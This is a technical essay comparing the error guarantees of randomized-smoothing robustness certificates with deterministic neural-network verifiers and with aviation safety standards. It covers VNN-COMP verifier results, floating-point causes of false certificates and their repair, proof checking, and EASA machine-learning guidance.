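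The IEC 61508 annex distinguishes the failure rate a developer claims from the confidence in that claim, 1 − α. A smoothing certificate gives 0.999 confidence that no perturbation within the radius changes the answer, and it includes no failure rate. Its certification error of 0.001 is therefore an α and should be compared with the annex's 0.01 or 0.05, both of which are less strict. It should not be compared with 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is a failure rate.

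The annex attaches one confidence level to one claim about a whole program, while a safety argument may depend on thousands of certificates. If the argument needs all of them to be right, the annex's figure should be compared with their combined error rather than the α of a single certificate.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, made a similar distinction when they looked back on their 1993 paper. They wrote that good development practice is evidence that a program may have no relevant faults, not that a faulty program fails rarely. They called the probability of having no such faults the probability of perfection, and complained that standards confuse it with failure rates. A certificate is also evidence of a kind of perfection, but only within one small region around one image.

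Their distinction is also a reply to practitioners who cite the 1993 papers as a reason to avoid probabilities altogether. Littlewood and Strigini object that doubt about a claim remains whether or not anyone puts a number on it, and that a calculation showing limited confidence is useful. By this standard, a stated α is an advantage of smoothing, as long as the reader doesn't mistake it for the total doubt about the system.

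### Ten votes a second

When a system samples during operation, however, its prediction error can be a true probability of error per demand. This holds for PREDICT, the run-time procedure of Cohen and colleagues, because it takes a new vote on every image.

PREDICT is also unusual among software because its mistakes are random, so it can return different answers when run twice on the same image. Daniels and Tudor object to failure rates for software because a program behaves the same way whenever the exact conditions recur, which makes its reliability either 1 or 0. PREDICT's errors resemble random hardware failures, except that a theorem limits their probability and the developer can choose the limit.

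Suppose a car's camera system makes ten decisions a second, or 36,000 an hour, each with an α of 0.001. The guarantee then allows up to 36 wrong votes an hour on average. If each wrong vote could be catastrophic and the limit were 10⁻⁹ per hour, the error per decision could be at most 10⁻⁹/36,000, or about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴. Butler and Finelli make the same conversion for flight software and get 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵, because they allow a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight.

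The number of noisy copies needed grows in proportion to ln(1/α), so the smaller error takes about 4.5 times as many (31.2/6.9 ≈ 4.5). PREDICT could still reach the smaller error with only 100 copies, but it would abstain unless the vote split at least 87 to 13, instead of 67 to 33. With 450 copies, a split of 68 to 32 is enough. At 1.1 milliseconds per pass, 450 copies take half a second, so a system that must decide ten times a second would need to spread them over about five cards.

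A real system would be very unlikely to reach the upper limit of 36 wrong votes, because PREDICT's error comes close to α only when two labels are almost tied. If the ideal classifier gives the right label 90 percent of the votes, the chance that PREDICT, using 100 noisy copies, returns a different label is below 10⁻⁴⁰. An attacker could push images towards a tie, but each decision's error probability would still be at most α, provided the system draws its noise after the attack.

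A car can also wait for several votes before it acts. Suppose it changes course only after five identical readings in a row, which takes half a second. The probability that all five differ from the ideal classifier's answers is at most 0.001⁵, or 10⁻¹⁵. An hour contains 36,000 such runs, so the expected number of fully wrong runs per hour is at most 3.6 × 10⁻¹¹. The probabilities can be multiplied because each vote uses fresh noise. Butler and Finelli could not assume the same independence between programs from different teams.

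Only the sampling errors are independent, though. If glare makes the ideal smoothed classifier misread a lorry, it will probably misread it in all five frames, and using a larger number of noisy copies will only reproduce the wrong answer more reliably. On ImageNet the smoothed classifier was wrong on 23 percent of test images. At ten images a second, that would be more than 8,000 wrong answers an hour, against at most 36 from sampling. A car's task is easier than sorting photographs into a thousand categories, but its classifier would have to be extremely accurate before the sampling error mattered.

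A system that computes a full certificate for every frame also risks an error each time, and the same hourly calculation gives the rate of overstated radii. Most of these would be harmless, because a failure would also require a disturbance at the very edge of the certified region in the same frame.

### A one-in-a-thousand failure that the FAA accepts

The FAA does accept a probability of one in a thousand in one case, for latent failures. A latent failure is one that nobody notices when it happens, such as a backup pump that seizes while the main pump is working. If a latent failure and one other failure would together be catastrophic, the applicant must keep the probability that the latent failure is already present to at most 1/1000. In the agency's example, the other part's failure rate must then be about 10⁻⁶ per flight hour, because 1/1000 × 10⁻⁶ gives the required 10⁻⁹.

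The probability of a hidden failure is roughly the part's failure rate multiplied by the time between inspections. A part that fails four times in a million hours and is inspected every 1,000 hours has a 4/1000 chance of having failed unnoticed. In an FAA worked example that includes this part, the combined probability of the pair is 10⁻⁹, but the FAA still rejects the pair because the hidden failure exceeds its own limit. Inspecting the part every 250 hours would reduce that chance to 1/1000.

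The aviation rule illustrates the sound principle that a fairly large chance of error in one layer can be tolerable when an independent layer backs it up. In a car, a radar that detects obstacles without using the camera could be that second layer. A false certificate from smoothing is hidden, like the failure in the aviation rule, and its probability is also usually limited to 1/1000. A developer might be tempted to argue that this limit is acceptable if an input that exploits the error turns up no more than once in a million hours.

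But the rule does not authorize treating neural networks this way. The FAA applies it to physical parts with known failure rates, and each inspection restarts the period in which a failure could go unnoticed. For a network, nobody has measured the second factor of 10⁻⁶ per hour, and someone searching for weak inputs could raise it to nearly 1. The FAA also adds up the probabilities of the hidden failures that could combine with the same second failure, and the total must stay below 1/1000. By comparison, the error limits of ten thousand certificates at an α of 0.001 add up to 10.

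Even if the FAA's rule applied, it would not support a certification error α of 0.001. Applicants must eliminate hidden failures as far as is practical before using the 1/1000 limit for those that remain. A developer who can make α a million times smaller with a one-time run of three times as many noisy copies, before the system enters service, would have no good reason to leave it at 0.001.

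## Are deterministic certificates free of error in practice?

A deterministic certificate can be wrong in practice, even though its mathematics allows no chance of error, because the program that computes it can contain bugs and rounding errors. A safety assessor might overlook this because the certificate has no α. When Hu and colleagues ask for "absolute" guarantees in security-critical uses, they are comparing smoothing's stated error with the unstated error of deterministic methods.

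### What counts as a formal proof in aviation

DO-333, the 2011 supplement to the flight-software standard DO-178C, lets developers replace some tests with formal analysis. *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* (Brown, Delseny and colleagues, 2010), which explains the draft on behalf of the group writing it, defines formal analysis as a sound method applied to a model whose meaning is mathematically unambiguous. *Relation to safety standards*, a page by the analysis-tool vendor AbsInt, quotes the published definition: a sound method "never asserts a property to be true when it is not true". Applicants must justify the soundness of each method they use and every assumption behind it, such as those about the computer that will run the software.

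DO-333 covers three kinds of method. Theorem proving builds a mathematical argument step by step, model checking explores every state that a model can reach, and abstract interpretation keeps a conservative estimate of everything a program might compute. Bound propagation is abstract interpretation applied to a neural network. NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* describes how the avionics company Rockwell Collins tried all three on a flight guidance system, though not as a complete certification effort.

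Verification researchers insist on soundness partly because sound results can be combined in any number without accumulating error. To answer one question about a network, a verifier often splits the input region into thousands of smaller boxes and proves each one separately. If each proof had some chance of being wrong, the verifier would have to add up those chances. This advantage over smoothing certificates is smaller than it looks, because the union bound limits the total chance of error to the sum of the individual chances, and a smaller α for each certificate takes few extra samples. But choosing α this way requires knowing roughly how many claims the argument will use, and keeping to that number.

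Soundness also suits requirements that say "always" or "never". Brown and colleagues note that a finite set of tests generally cannot verify such a requirement, while a formal analysis may, because it covers every case. They add that constructing a proof may be very hard, but checking a finished one automatically is usually trivial. Smoothing also covers every perturbation within the radius, but it doesn't produce a proof that someone else can recheck. With smoothing, an assessor who receives 100,000 recorded votes has to repeat the sampling or trust whoever did it. Easwaran raised this objection to probabilistic proofs.

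### Could a sampled certificate qualify?

A smoothing certificate does not meet the DO-333 definition, however small α is, because the definition allows no chance of error, not even one in 2¹²⁸. The box-splitting method of Li and colleagues could qualify in principle, because it uses random samples only to decide where to split.

A developer could try to get round this by instead proving that the certifier issues a false certificate with probability at most α. Such a proof could be sound for a given program and an ideal source of random bits, and it would be a legitimate formal analysis of the certifier. But it would not establish that the network's answer is stable around a particular image, so the people who set the system's requirements would first have to agree that the weaker statement is enough.

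The samples don't work as test evidence either. In DO-178C, a test checks the software against a requirement and has an expected result. In the worked case from earlier, 1,000 of the 100,000 noisy copies returned a different label, so a tester who expected the right label each time would have to record 1,000 failures. The requirement would have to refer to the majority vote instead. Even then, developers must also show that their tests have exercised the structure of the code, which means little for a neural network because nearly the same multiplications and additions run for every image. Treating the certificate as a set of tests would also discard its theorem, which is the part that applies to images nobody has tried.

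A sampled certificate is stronger than testing and weaker than formal analysis, and the flight-software rules have no category for it. That could change. The 1992 version of the standard mentioned formal methods only briefly, as an alternative, and they did not get their own supplement until 2011.

Many deterministic certificates for neural networks would also struggle to qualify. Most verifiers assume the network calculates with exact real numbers, but the deployed network rounds after every operation, so the applicant would have to justify that assumption. Brown and colleagues add that the finished program must still be tested, whatever has been proved about its source code. AbsInt gives transient hardware faults as one reason for this testing.

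### How often verifiers are wrong

Since 2020, developers of neural-network verifiers have entered their tools in VNN-COMP, an annual competition. Each problem consists of a network, a region of inputs and a property, such as "the label does not change". A tool can claim that the property holds throughout the region, produce a counterexample, or give up. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the results for 13 tools on 3,373 main-track problems in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

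| Tool | Proofs nobody refuted | Valid counterexamples | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NNV | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| Bright | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| CORA | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Act | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| n2v | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
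| Agate | 254 | 0 | 955 |
| SobolBox | 204 | 355 | 2 |

The last column overstates the number of false proofs because it also counts answers whose counterexample was missing or invalid. Those false alarms waste an engineer's time but don't make an unsafe network look safe. Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples, which probably explains most of the 955. For the other tools, the published totals don't separate the two kinds of error. Those tools gave 180 wrong answers, 152 of them from NeuralSAT and nnenum. About 3.4 percent of NeuralSAT's answers and 4 percent of nnenum's were wrong, compared with a customary α of 0.1 percent.

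The two best tools did far better, with one incorrect answer in 6,273 between them. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built one of them, Vibecheck, in two months with an AI coding assistant.

A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. Despite this penalty, guessing raises a tool's average score whenever the guess has more than a 93.75 percent chance (150/160) of being correct. A sampled certificate with a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong would lower the average score per answer from 10 points to about 9.84.

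Some entrants already rely on probability. Both NNV and n2v include a method based on conformal prediction, which sets its bounds from sample data, and the NNV team acknowledges that the method gives only probabilistic guarantees. The rules have no separate score for such answers. SobolBox searches for the network's extreme outputs with well-spread sample points and declares the property true if none of them violates it. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". Unlike a smoothing certificate, they have no bound on the chance of error. In the previous year's competition, SobolBox gave 55 incorrect answers, the most of any tool, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

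### Errors that nobody can see

The organisers usually don't know the right answer to a problem, so they mark a claimed proof as wrong only when another tool produces a valid counterexample. A false proof earns full points if no other tool refutes it.

A verifier's false proofs can go undetected when no tool finds a counterexample. One set of 200 problems tests whether tiny changes to an image can alter the answers of two vision transformers, which are difficult to verify. Its designers removed nearly all the images on which a standard attack succeeded, and they warn that the set may not expose unsound verifiers. Act claimed proofs for all 200 problems, while the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 123, and no tool found a counterexample. On a set of CIFAR-100 images, by contrast, Act proved 35 cases and α,β-CROWN proved 127. Act's 200 proofs may all be genuine, but a program that answered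 "holds" to every problem without checking would have received the same score.

Researchers have therefore built problems whose answers they know in advance. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester starts from random logic formulas with true/false variables and translates each into a small network. The network has a counterexample exactly when some assignment of the variables makes the formula true, which is the case for half of the 100 formulas. The α,β-CROWN team built another set, SoundnessBench, in which some problems contain hidden counterexamples that the usual attack methods have difficulty finding.

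These two sets make up 160 of the 3,373 problems, but they produced all the incorrect answers found from α,β-CROWN, CORA and SuperSimple, including 14 from SuperSimple, and eight of NeuralSAT's. α,β-CROWN made its error on the benchmark its own team had proposed. Without the two sets, α,β-CROWN, CORA and SuperSimple would have appeared error-free.

A clean record is also weaker evidence than it seems. Nobody refuted any of Vibecheck's 1,947 proofs. If the problems were a random sample and every false proof came to light, we could say with 99.9 percent confidence, by the same rule for counting failure-free trials, that fewer than 0.35 percent of its proofs are false. That limit is 3.5 times the usual α of 0.1 percent. The true rate may be zero, and there are theoretical reasons to expect it to be very low, but these competition results cannot establish a limit as low as the one the smoothing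 theorem guarantees.

### Rounding errors in verifiers

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds the rest away. In the 32-bit format that many networks use, the numbers just above 16,777,216 are 2 apart. Suppose part of a network adds 16,777,216 to 1.5 and then subtracts 16,777,216. The format cannot represent the exact sum, 16,777,217.5, so the computer rounds it to 16,777,218 and ends up with 2. If it cancels the two large numbers first, it gets 1.5.

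A verifier that uses exact arithmetic, or cancels in the other order, would correctly prove that this output never exceeds 1.8 when the input is 1.5, even though the deployed network would return 2. Ordinary networks rarely contain such extreme numbers, but someone who wants a false certificate can add them.

Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, cite Jia and Rinard (2021) and Zombori et al. (2021) as showing that numerical errors can lead solver-based verifiers to issue false certificates. They don't consider the problem fundamental. A verifier can avoid it by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, which keeps the true value inside the interval, and some tools already do this.

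Outward rounding accounts for rounding errors in the verifier's own arithmetic, but it does not guarantee that the deployed computer will calculate the same thing. In the example, the verifier could round outwards at every step, cancel the large numbers first and still prove a limit of 1.8. That proof would hold on the deployed machine only if the verifier had followed the same operations in the same order and at the same precision. The order may vary on graphics cards, which often split a long sum between many processors. A network can also be built so that its behaviour changes with the order and precision of the deployed arithmetic, and attacks of this kind have worked against several well-known verifiers. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness only for calculations on an ordinary processor, but they also use graphics cards for larger networks.

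VNN-COMP shows that rounding matters even when nobody is trying to exploit it. In 2025, the organisers found that the same counterexample could violate the property on one machine but not on another, because it produced different outputs on different hardware. They scored the competition twice, once exactly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. With the tolerance, the number of accepted proofs fell by 382 for SobolBox, 19 for NNV, 18 for CORA, 12 for NeuralSAT and 2 for PyRAT.

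Not all of those losses are real mistakes. Ladner and colleagues point out that a tolerance relaxes the property being checked, so one tool can correctly prove the original property while another finds a counterexample to the relaxed one. For 2026, they required every counterexample to satisfy the input limits exactly, and ran it in a fixed software environment. If its output violates the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't treat the counterexample as evidence against another tool's proof. They concede that no such rule can define validity independently of the implementation when an output lies extremely close to the limit.

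Lipschitz networks are less exposed to rounding error. Voráček and Hein estimate this error at about 10⁻⁸ per layer in 32-bit arithmetic, and the networks cannot amplify it much because they limit how fast their outputs change. A program could track the error during the single forward pass and subtract it from the winning label's lead. This would matter more in 16-bit arithmetic, where the error is about 10⁻⁴.

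### False certificates from smoothing

Smoothing also has a rounding problem, and in the worst case it is more serious. Voráček and Hein built a base classifier that recognises which image the noise was added to.

Their simplest example has a single brightness value as input. The classifier subtracts 210/255 (about 0.82) from the noisy value x, adds it back, and outputs "1" if the result is exactly x. With exact arithmetic, it would always output "1". In floating-point arithmetic, adding noise to 0.82 rounds away the noise's finest digits, so subtracting 0.82 and adding it back nearly always gives x again. Noise added to 0 keeps those digits, and the test often rounds them away. With σ at 0.5, the classifier output "1" for practically all noisy copies of 0.82 but for only 46 percent of noisy copies of 0.

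The smoothed classifier answers "1" at 0.82 and "0" at 0. But with 100,000 unanimous votes, the standard procedure certifies a radius of 1.9 around 0.82, more than twice the distance to 0. The error comes from rounding, not from the votes or the Clopper–Pearson bound. The smoothing theorem assumes that the noisy copies of the two inputs overlap, so that votes on one set give information about the other. Rounding makes it possible to tell which input each copy came from.

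These marks add up across the values in an image. Voráček and Hein show that if at least half of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image are not close to black, each of those values can be shifted by at most 2/255 so that a noisy version of the original value has at most a 99 percent chance of also being possible for the shifted one. Over 1,536 positions, the chance that a whole noisy image could have come from either the original or the altered image is at most 0.99¹⁵³⁶, or about 2 × 10⁻⁷. Among 100,000 noisy copies of the original, probably none could also have come from the altered image.

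Voráček and Hein used this to design a classifier, built only from standard layers, that receives false certificates for 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. At an α of 0.001, the standard procedure certifies the correct label for every image at a radius of 3, although each has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. Lowering α would not help, just as it doesn't help against noise of the wrong shape. A dishonest company could combine this classifier with a normal network so that the false guarantees appear only on a test set the company knows or has obtained through a leak. Voráček and Hein compare this to the diesel scandal, in which car manufacturers' software detected emissions tests.

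All of these certificates are false by design, and nothing suggests that ordinary training produces such a network. But the result contradicts the common claim that smoothing works for any base classifier, because exceptions are easy to build in standard software. An earlier attempt by Jin and colleagues to find false certificates through rounding appears to have counted chance losses near the edge of the radius as successes.

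### Smoothing without rounding error

Voráček and Hein's repair relies on digital images having only 256 brightness levels. It removes the finest digits before the input reaches the network.

1. Define the base classifier so that it first rounds each noisy value to the nearest whole brightness level. The scale extends well below black and above white to leave room for the noise.
2. Since only a few thousand rounded values are possible, calculate the exact probability of each one in advance, with software that can use as many digits as necessary.
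3. To draw noise, generate a random 64-bit whole number and look up which value it corresponds to. No floating-point noise is involved.
4. Count the votes and compute the radius as before.

The procedure needs only a fair source of random bits. A 64-bit number cannot match the probabilities exactly, but the chance that this affects any value in 100,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet picture is below 4 in a million. The program can also detect doubtful draws and count them as votes against the certificate.

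On 500 CIFAR-10 images and an ordinary network, certified accuracy differed from the standard procedure's by at most 0.4 percentage points. With σ at 0.5, both procedures had a certified accuracy of 50.2 percent at a radius of 0.5. The earlier one-value example now gets a radius of 0.6, which is correct because the nearest known input that changes the answer is 0.82 away.

The repaired method takes almost no extra time if the developer draws one set of noise and reuses it for all images. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image this way took 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82. Drawing fresh noise for every image raised the time to 31.7 seconds on CIFAR-10, and from about 8.7 to 129 seconds on ImageNet with 10,000 copies. Reusing the noise keeps each certificate's error probability at or below α, but the errors are no longer independent, so one unlucky draw could make many certificates wrong at once. The union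 bound still holds, and the network and the images must again be final before the developer draws the noise.

Once repaired, smoothing has an advantage over most deterministic methods. Its theorem holds for any base classifier, including one that makes rounding errors or behaves randomly, provided that the classifier's answers don't depend on earlier inputs. The votes come from the network as it runs on a real machine, so the certificate accounts for the network's internal rounding. A solver that verifies an idealised network has to account for that rounding separately.

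Moving a smoothed network to a different graphics card can change the base classifier slightly, but the effect is easy to bound. If the new card labels one noisy copy in 10,000 differently, the true vote share p falls by at most 0.0001. In the worked case, a drop of that size reduces the supported radius from 1.145 to 1.143.

The same calculation applies to occasional hardware faults. If a fault turned ten of the 100,000 votes into votes for the certified label, the radius would be overstated by about 0.002. A solver is more fragile, because one corrupted comparison could make it discard a box that contains a counterexample, and the final answer would look like any other proof. Smoothing does not, however, tolerate a chip that makes the same mistake every time, or a fault in the short calculation that turns the vote count into a radius.

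### Checking the proof instead of trusting the tool

The best way to guard against verifier bugs is to have the verifier output a proof that a much simpler program can check. For a network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, the proof can be a list of cases. In each case, every unit is on, off, or bounded by linear limits, so any counterexample must satisfy a set of linear inequalities.

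Proving that such a set of inequalities has no solution takes one multiplier per inequality. Suppose a counterexample would need x ≤ 1, y ≤ 2 and x + y ≥ 4. With a multiplier of 1 for each, the first two add up to x + y ≤ 3, which contradicts the third. Finding the multipliers may take a long search on a graphics card with rounded numbers, but the checker only has to multiply and add, which it can do with exact fractions. If rounding in the search produced bad multipliers, the contradiction does not appear and the checker rejects the proof. The checker is small enough for someone to prove its code correct with a theorem prover.

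When a proof checker confirms a verifier's result, an assessor no longer has to trust most of the verifier. The assessor still has to trust the checker, the hardware that runs it, and the translation of the requirement into a formal property. Translation has caused problems before. Ladner and colleagues report that the competition's old format for stating properties had no precise syntax, so every team wrote its own program to read it, and the tools accepted slightly different versions. If a tool misreads the property, even a correct proof doesn't establish what was asked. A new version of the format in 2026 came with a formal grammar and shared software for reading it. Brown and colleagues also want a person to review whether the formal statement captures the original requirement, which a proof checker cannot do.

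Neural network verifiers do not yet routinely produce checkable proofs, and the VNN-COMP organisers describe requiring them as a longer-term goal. A verifier that splits a problem into a million boxes must record a contradiction for each one, and arithmetic with exact fractions is slow, so proof checking will probably be practical for small control networks long before it is for image classifiers.

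Testing can catch some errors. Act runs the network on sample inputs and checks whether the outputs fall inside the verifier's calculated bounds. An output outside the bounds proves that something is wrong. Act still gave ten incorrect answers in 2026, so this check is not enough to rule out errors.

Running two verifiers also helps, but less than it appears to. SuperSimple uses a software library from the α,β-CROWN team, and Vibecheck uses some of the same techniques. Tools that overlap like this may fail on the same problems, as Knight and Leveson's 27 programs did.

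### A bounded error and an unmeasured one

The probability of perfection, the chance that a program has no relevant faults, is also a useful concept for deterministic certificates. A verifier's proof makes the claim more likely to be true, but the claim could still be false if the tool has a bug. There is no agreed figure for this remaining doubt. For a smoothing certificate, the total doubt is at most α plus the probability of a fault in the sampling code, the random-number generator or the hardware. A deterministic certificate has no α, so all of its doubt comes from possible faults in software or hardware.

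When α is 0.001, sampling error may well account for most of the doubt about a smoothing certificate, and a good deterministic verifier may deserve more confidence. When α is 2⁻¹²⁸, sampling error is negligible, and an assessor has to decide which program is more likely to contain a mistake. The smoothing certifier does little more than add noise, count votes and look up a bound, so two teams could write it independently and compare their results. A modern verifier combines bound propagation, optimisation and a search over many thousands of cases. With the rounding repair in place, the smoothing software is probably easier to trust.

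An unlucky draw of noise usually makes a radius slightly too large, whereas a bug can make a certificate wrong by any amount and will repeat the error on every rerun. Someone who discovers the bug can exploit it repeatedly, as in the attacks on OpenSSL's primality test.

Developers can fix a bug in a deterministic verifier for good, while smoothing's α is part of the method. Agate's developer, for example, fixed the fault in its counterexamples after the competition. But new versions bring new bugs. nnenum gave no incorrect answers in 2025 and 58 in 2026, after its developers had changed how it handles some types of layer. NeuralSAT went from 5 incorrect answers to 94, although both reports list the same version of its code. That increase may therefore come from new test problems and stricter checks, in which case some of the faults were probably there all along.

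A deterministic certificate is clearly better than a high-probability one when it comes with a proof that an independent checker has accepted, because the only remaining doubts are whether the checker, a short program, is correct and whether the property is stated correctly. Without such a proof, the verifier can also be wrong, so an assessor who rejects smoothing because its error is not zero should ask the verifier's developers for its error rate and how they measured it.

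## What do regulators and standards bodies accept from machine-learning developers?

No regulator appears to have ruled publicly on whether a randomized-smoothing certificate counts as evidence of robustness. As of October 2026, a search of trade-press reports and public guidance from EASA, the FAA and the European Union found no such ruling. The search did not cover draft standards still in committee or EASA's exchanges with individual applicants, which mostly stay confidential.

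Published guidance mainly covers the properties a developer must demonstrate, such as stability under sensor noise. It usually lets the developer choose the method and the pass mark, so a regulator may not have to decide whether a guarantee based on sampling is good enough until an applicant proposes one.

### EASA's objectives for a trained network

The most detailed text is Issue 02 of EASA's Concept Paper on machine learning, released in March 2024. It covers systems that assist a person (Level 1) or work alongside one and make some decisions under human oversight (Level 2). The paper lists numbered objectives, most of them with an "anticipated means of compliance", the kind of evidence EASA expects to accept. EASA cautions that the paper is not yet definitive guidance and that following it does not guarantee approval. However, EASA already applies its concept papers to certification projects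 through special conditions, which are extra requirements for designs that its rules did not foresee.

| Objective | What the applicant has to provide | Evidence EASA anticipates |
|---|---|---|
| LM-02 | Measures of robustness and stability, with acceptable levels, at the planning stage | Levels that the applicant chooses for the intended use |
| LM-04, LM-14 | Bounds on how much worse the network may perform on new data | Statistical learning theory, or a large separate test set |
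| LM-11 | An analysis of how stable the training process is | Effects of labelling errors, replaced data or a different random start |
| LM-12 | Stability of the trained network under expected disturbances, such as sensor noise | Verification cases across all intended operating conditions |
| LM-13 | Robustness of the trained network in adverse conditions | Tests with fog or snow, with inputs from outside the intended conditions, and with adversarial inputs; possibly formal methods |
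| IMP-09, IMP-10 | Stability and robustness of the network as implemented for the aircraft | Similar tests, without adversarial inputs on the list |

None of these objectives requires a proof that no small change to an input can alter the model's answer. LM-13 comes closest, but an adversarial test case covers only one altered input. EASA suggests searching for such inputs with an optimisation program, of the kind found in solver-based verifiers, and adding them to the training data. A verifier used this way is meant to find weaknesses, and a proof that none exist is a by-product.

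EASA calls formal methods a promising way to meet LM-13, but thinks current ones are limited to local evaluations, each covering the neighbourhood of one input. Smoothing has the same limit. Its certificates also don't meet DO-333's definition of a formal method, which allows no chance of error, so an applicant would have to present them as a different kind of evidence. LM-13 doesn't seem to prevent that. EASA describes its anticipated means of compliance as ones that applicants could use, and its acceptable means of compliance are not normally the only ones permitted.

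For adversarial inputs, a smoothing certificate would give EASA more than the test cases it asks for, but it is a poor fit for sensor noise. Under LM-02, the disturbances in a stability test should be representative of the intended operating conditions. Suppose a camera adds independent noise to every value, with a standard deviation of 2 brightness levels out of 255. On a 224×224 colour image, this noise has an L2 size of about 3 (2/255 × √150,528), far outside the radius of 1.145 in the worked case. Random noise is very unlikely to push the image in a harmful direction, but the certificate doesn't show that.

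The votes behind the certificate would be more useful here than the radius. In the worked case, the base classifier returned the same label on 99 percent of copies with noise 64 times as strong as the camera's. That is good evidence of stability under noise. A developer would still have to test at the camera's own noise level, because a network can in principle handle strong noise better than weak noise.

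### The network on the aircraft's own computer

EASA's implementation objectives address a weakness of deterministic certificates, which usually describe an idealised network that calculates with exact numbers. Developers often convert a trained network before installing it, for example to fixed-point arithmetic, which uses less computing power. Under IMP-06, the applicant must verify that the conversion has preserved the properties established earlier, and EASA expects this to require specific methods, such as formal methods. Under IMP-07, the applicant must also analyse the differences between the computer used for training and the one used to verify the final network.

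Smoothing would make part of this work easier, because votes sampled on the aircraft's own hardware already include the effects of conversion and rounding. A developer who sampled them on another machine could use a slightly smaller radius to allow for the difference.

Smoothing needs many passes through the network, and developers usually run them on graphics cards. EASA notes that its existing hardware guidance does not account for these chips, whose parallel operations can interfere with each other and may not run in a fixed order. A system that took a majority vote in flight would therefore depend on hardware outside that guidance. A Lipschitz network needs only one pass, so it could more easily run on a simpler chip that the guidance covers, such as a field-programmable gate array.

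### EASA already asks for a bound that may be wrong

Under LM-04, the applicant should provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds", which limit the gap between the error rate during development and the error rate in operation. Such a bound has the form Pr[gap < ε] > 1 − δ, where ε is the tolerated gap and δ is the chance that the bound is wrong. EASA calls such a bound "by nature a probabilistic statement", because it depends on which data the developer happened to collect.

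Here δ plays the same role as the certification error α, although a generalisation bound concerns the average input and a smoothing certificate concerns one particular input. In LM-04, EASA specifies no acceptable value for δ or ε. But it does ask for a claim with a stated chance of being wrong, so an EASA assessor who rejected smoothing only because α is above zero would have trouble justifying LM-04.

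The theory that EASA cites gives weak bounds for large networks. One version puts the gap below

√((d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ))/N),

where N is the number of training examples and d, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how many different labellings a family of models can fit. With d at one million, which is modest for a modern network, and a million training images, the formula gives 0.83. The error rate in operation could then be 83 percentage points above the rate in training, which is useless. Bringing the gap down to one percentage point would take about 124 billion images. EASA acknowledges that these bounds are often too large without an unreasonable amount of data.

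A large, separate test set works much better, because the bound no longer depends on the size of the network. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 35,000 independent test images are enough to show that the true error rate is at most one percentage point above the measured rate, with δ at 0.001. Cutting δ to 10⁻⁹ triples the number of images, while cutting the tolerated gap to a tenth of a point multiplies it by 100. As with smoothing, tightening the bound takes far more data than reducing the chance that it is wrong.

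EASA also warns that a developer who changes the network after seeing poor test results may have to collect a new independent test set, much as a developer using randomized smoothing needs fresh noise samples.

### Formal and statistical methods together

EASA and Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, tested formal methods on an industrial neural network in a project called ForMuLA (Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance), whose report appeared in April 2023. The network estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment, and ground staff use the estimate for maintenance. The partners used formal methods, with supporting statistical techniques, to check the quality of the data and the network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour.

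EASA counts this as concrete evidence that formal methods can help meet some of its main certification objectives, although the report recommends no particular tool. According to the report, the tools need further development before they can handle networks with many inputs. A bearing estimator that informs ground maintenance is also a fairly forgiving test case, and it provides little evidence of how the same methods would perform on a camera network that helps to land an aircraft.

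ForMuLA fed into a larger research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), which EASA started in 2022 with Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the company Numalis. According to EASA's project documents, the concept papers had left several areas where finding practicable evidence needed more research. EASA's project slides describe Numalis as a supplier of formal analysis for AI and as the editor of an international standard on AI robustness. So at least one firm that sells formal verification helped shape both the research and the standard. That doesn't make the research or the standard wrong, but smoothing had no comparable advocate in the consortium.

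The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, sorts methods for assessing robustness into statistical, formal and empirical ones. Part 2, from 2023, covers only formal methods and describes properties a developer might prove, such as stability (the answer stays the same throughout a region) and reachability (which outputs can occur). Work on a third part, for statistical methods, began later. The series gives developers a common vocabulary and procedure, but it doesn't set a required radius, an acceptable α or a minimum share of inputs that must pass.

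### Proposals that are not yet law

EASA is turning its guidance into rules in two steps. It published the first, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). The NPA contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI across aviation, which build on Issue 02 of the Concept Paper, according to the project's terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. The trade magazine Halldale, in *Navigating the Runway*, quotes EASA's plan to adjust the assurance requirements to the system's level of authority and its effect on safety.

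The second step will connect the general framework to the existing rules for particular areas, such as aircraft design and air traffic control. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported when the consultation opened that the second proposal would follow in 2026. It had not appeared by 10 September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. Comments on the first proposal had closed in March, and EASA had not yet published its responses. An applicant in late 2026 therefore still works from the Concept Paper and any special conditions EASA sets for the project.

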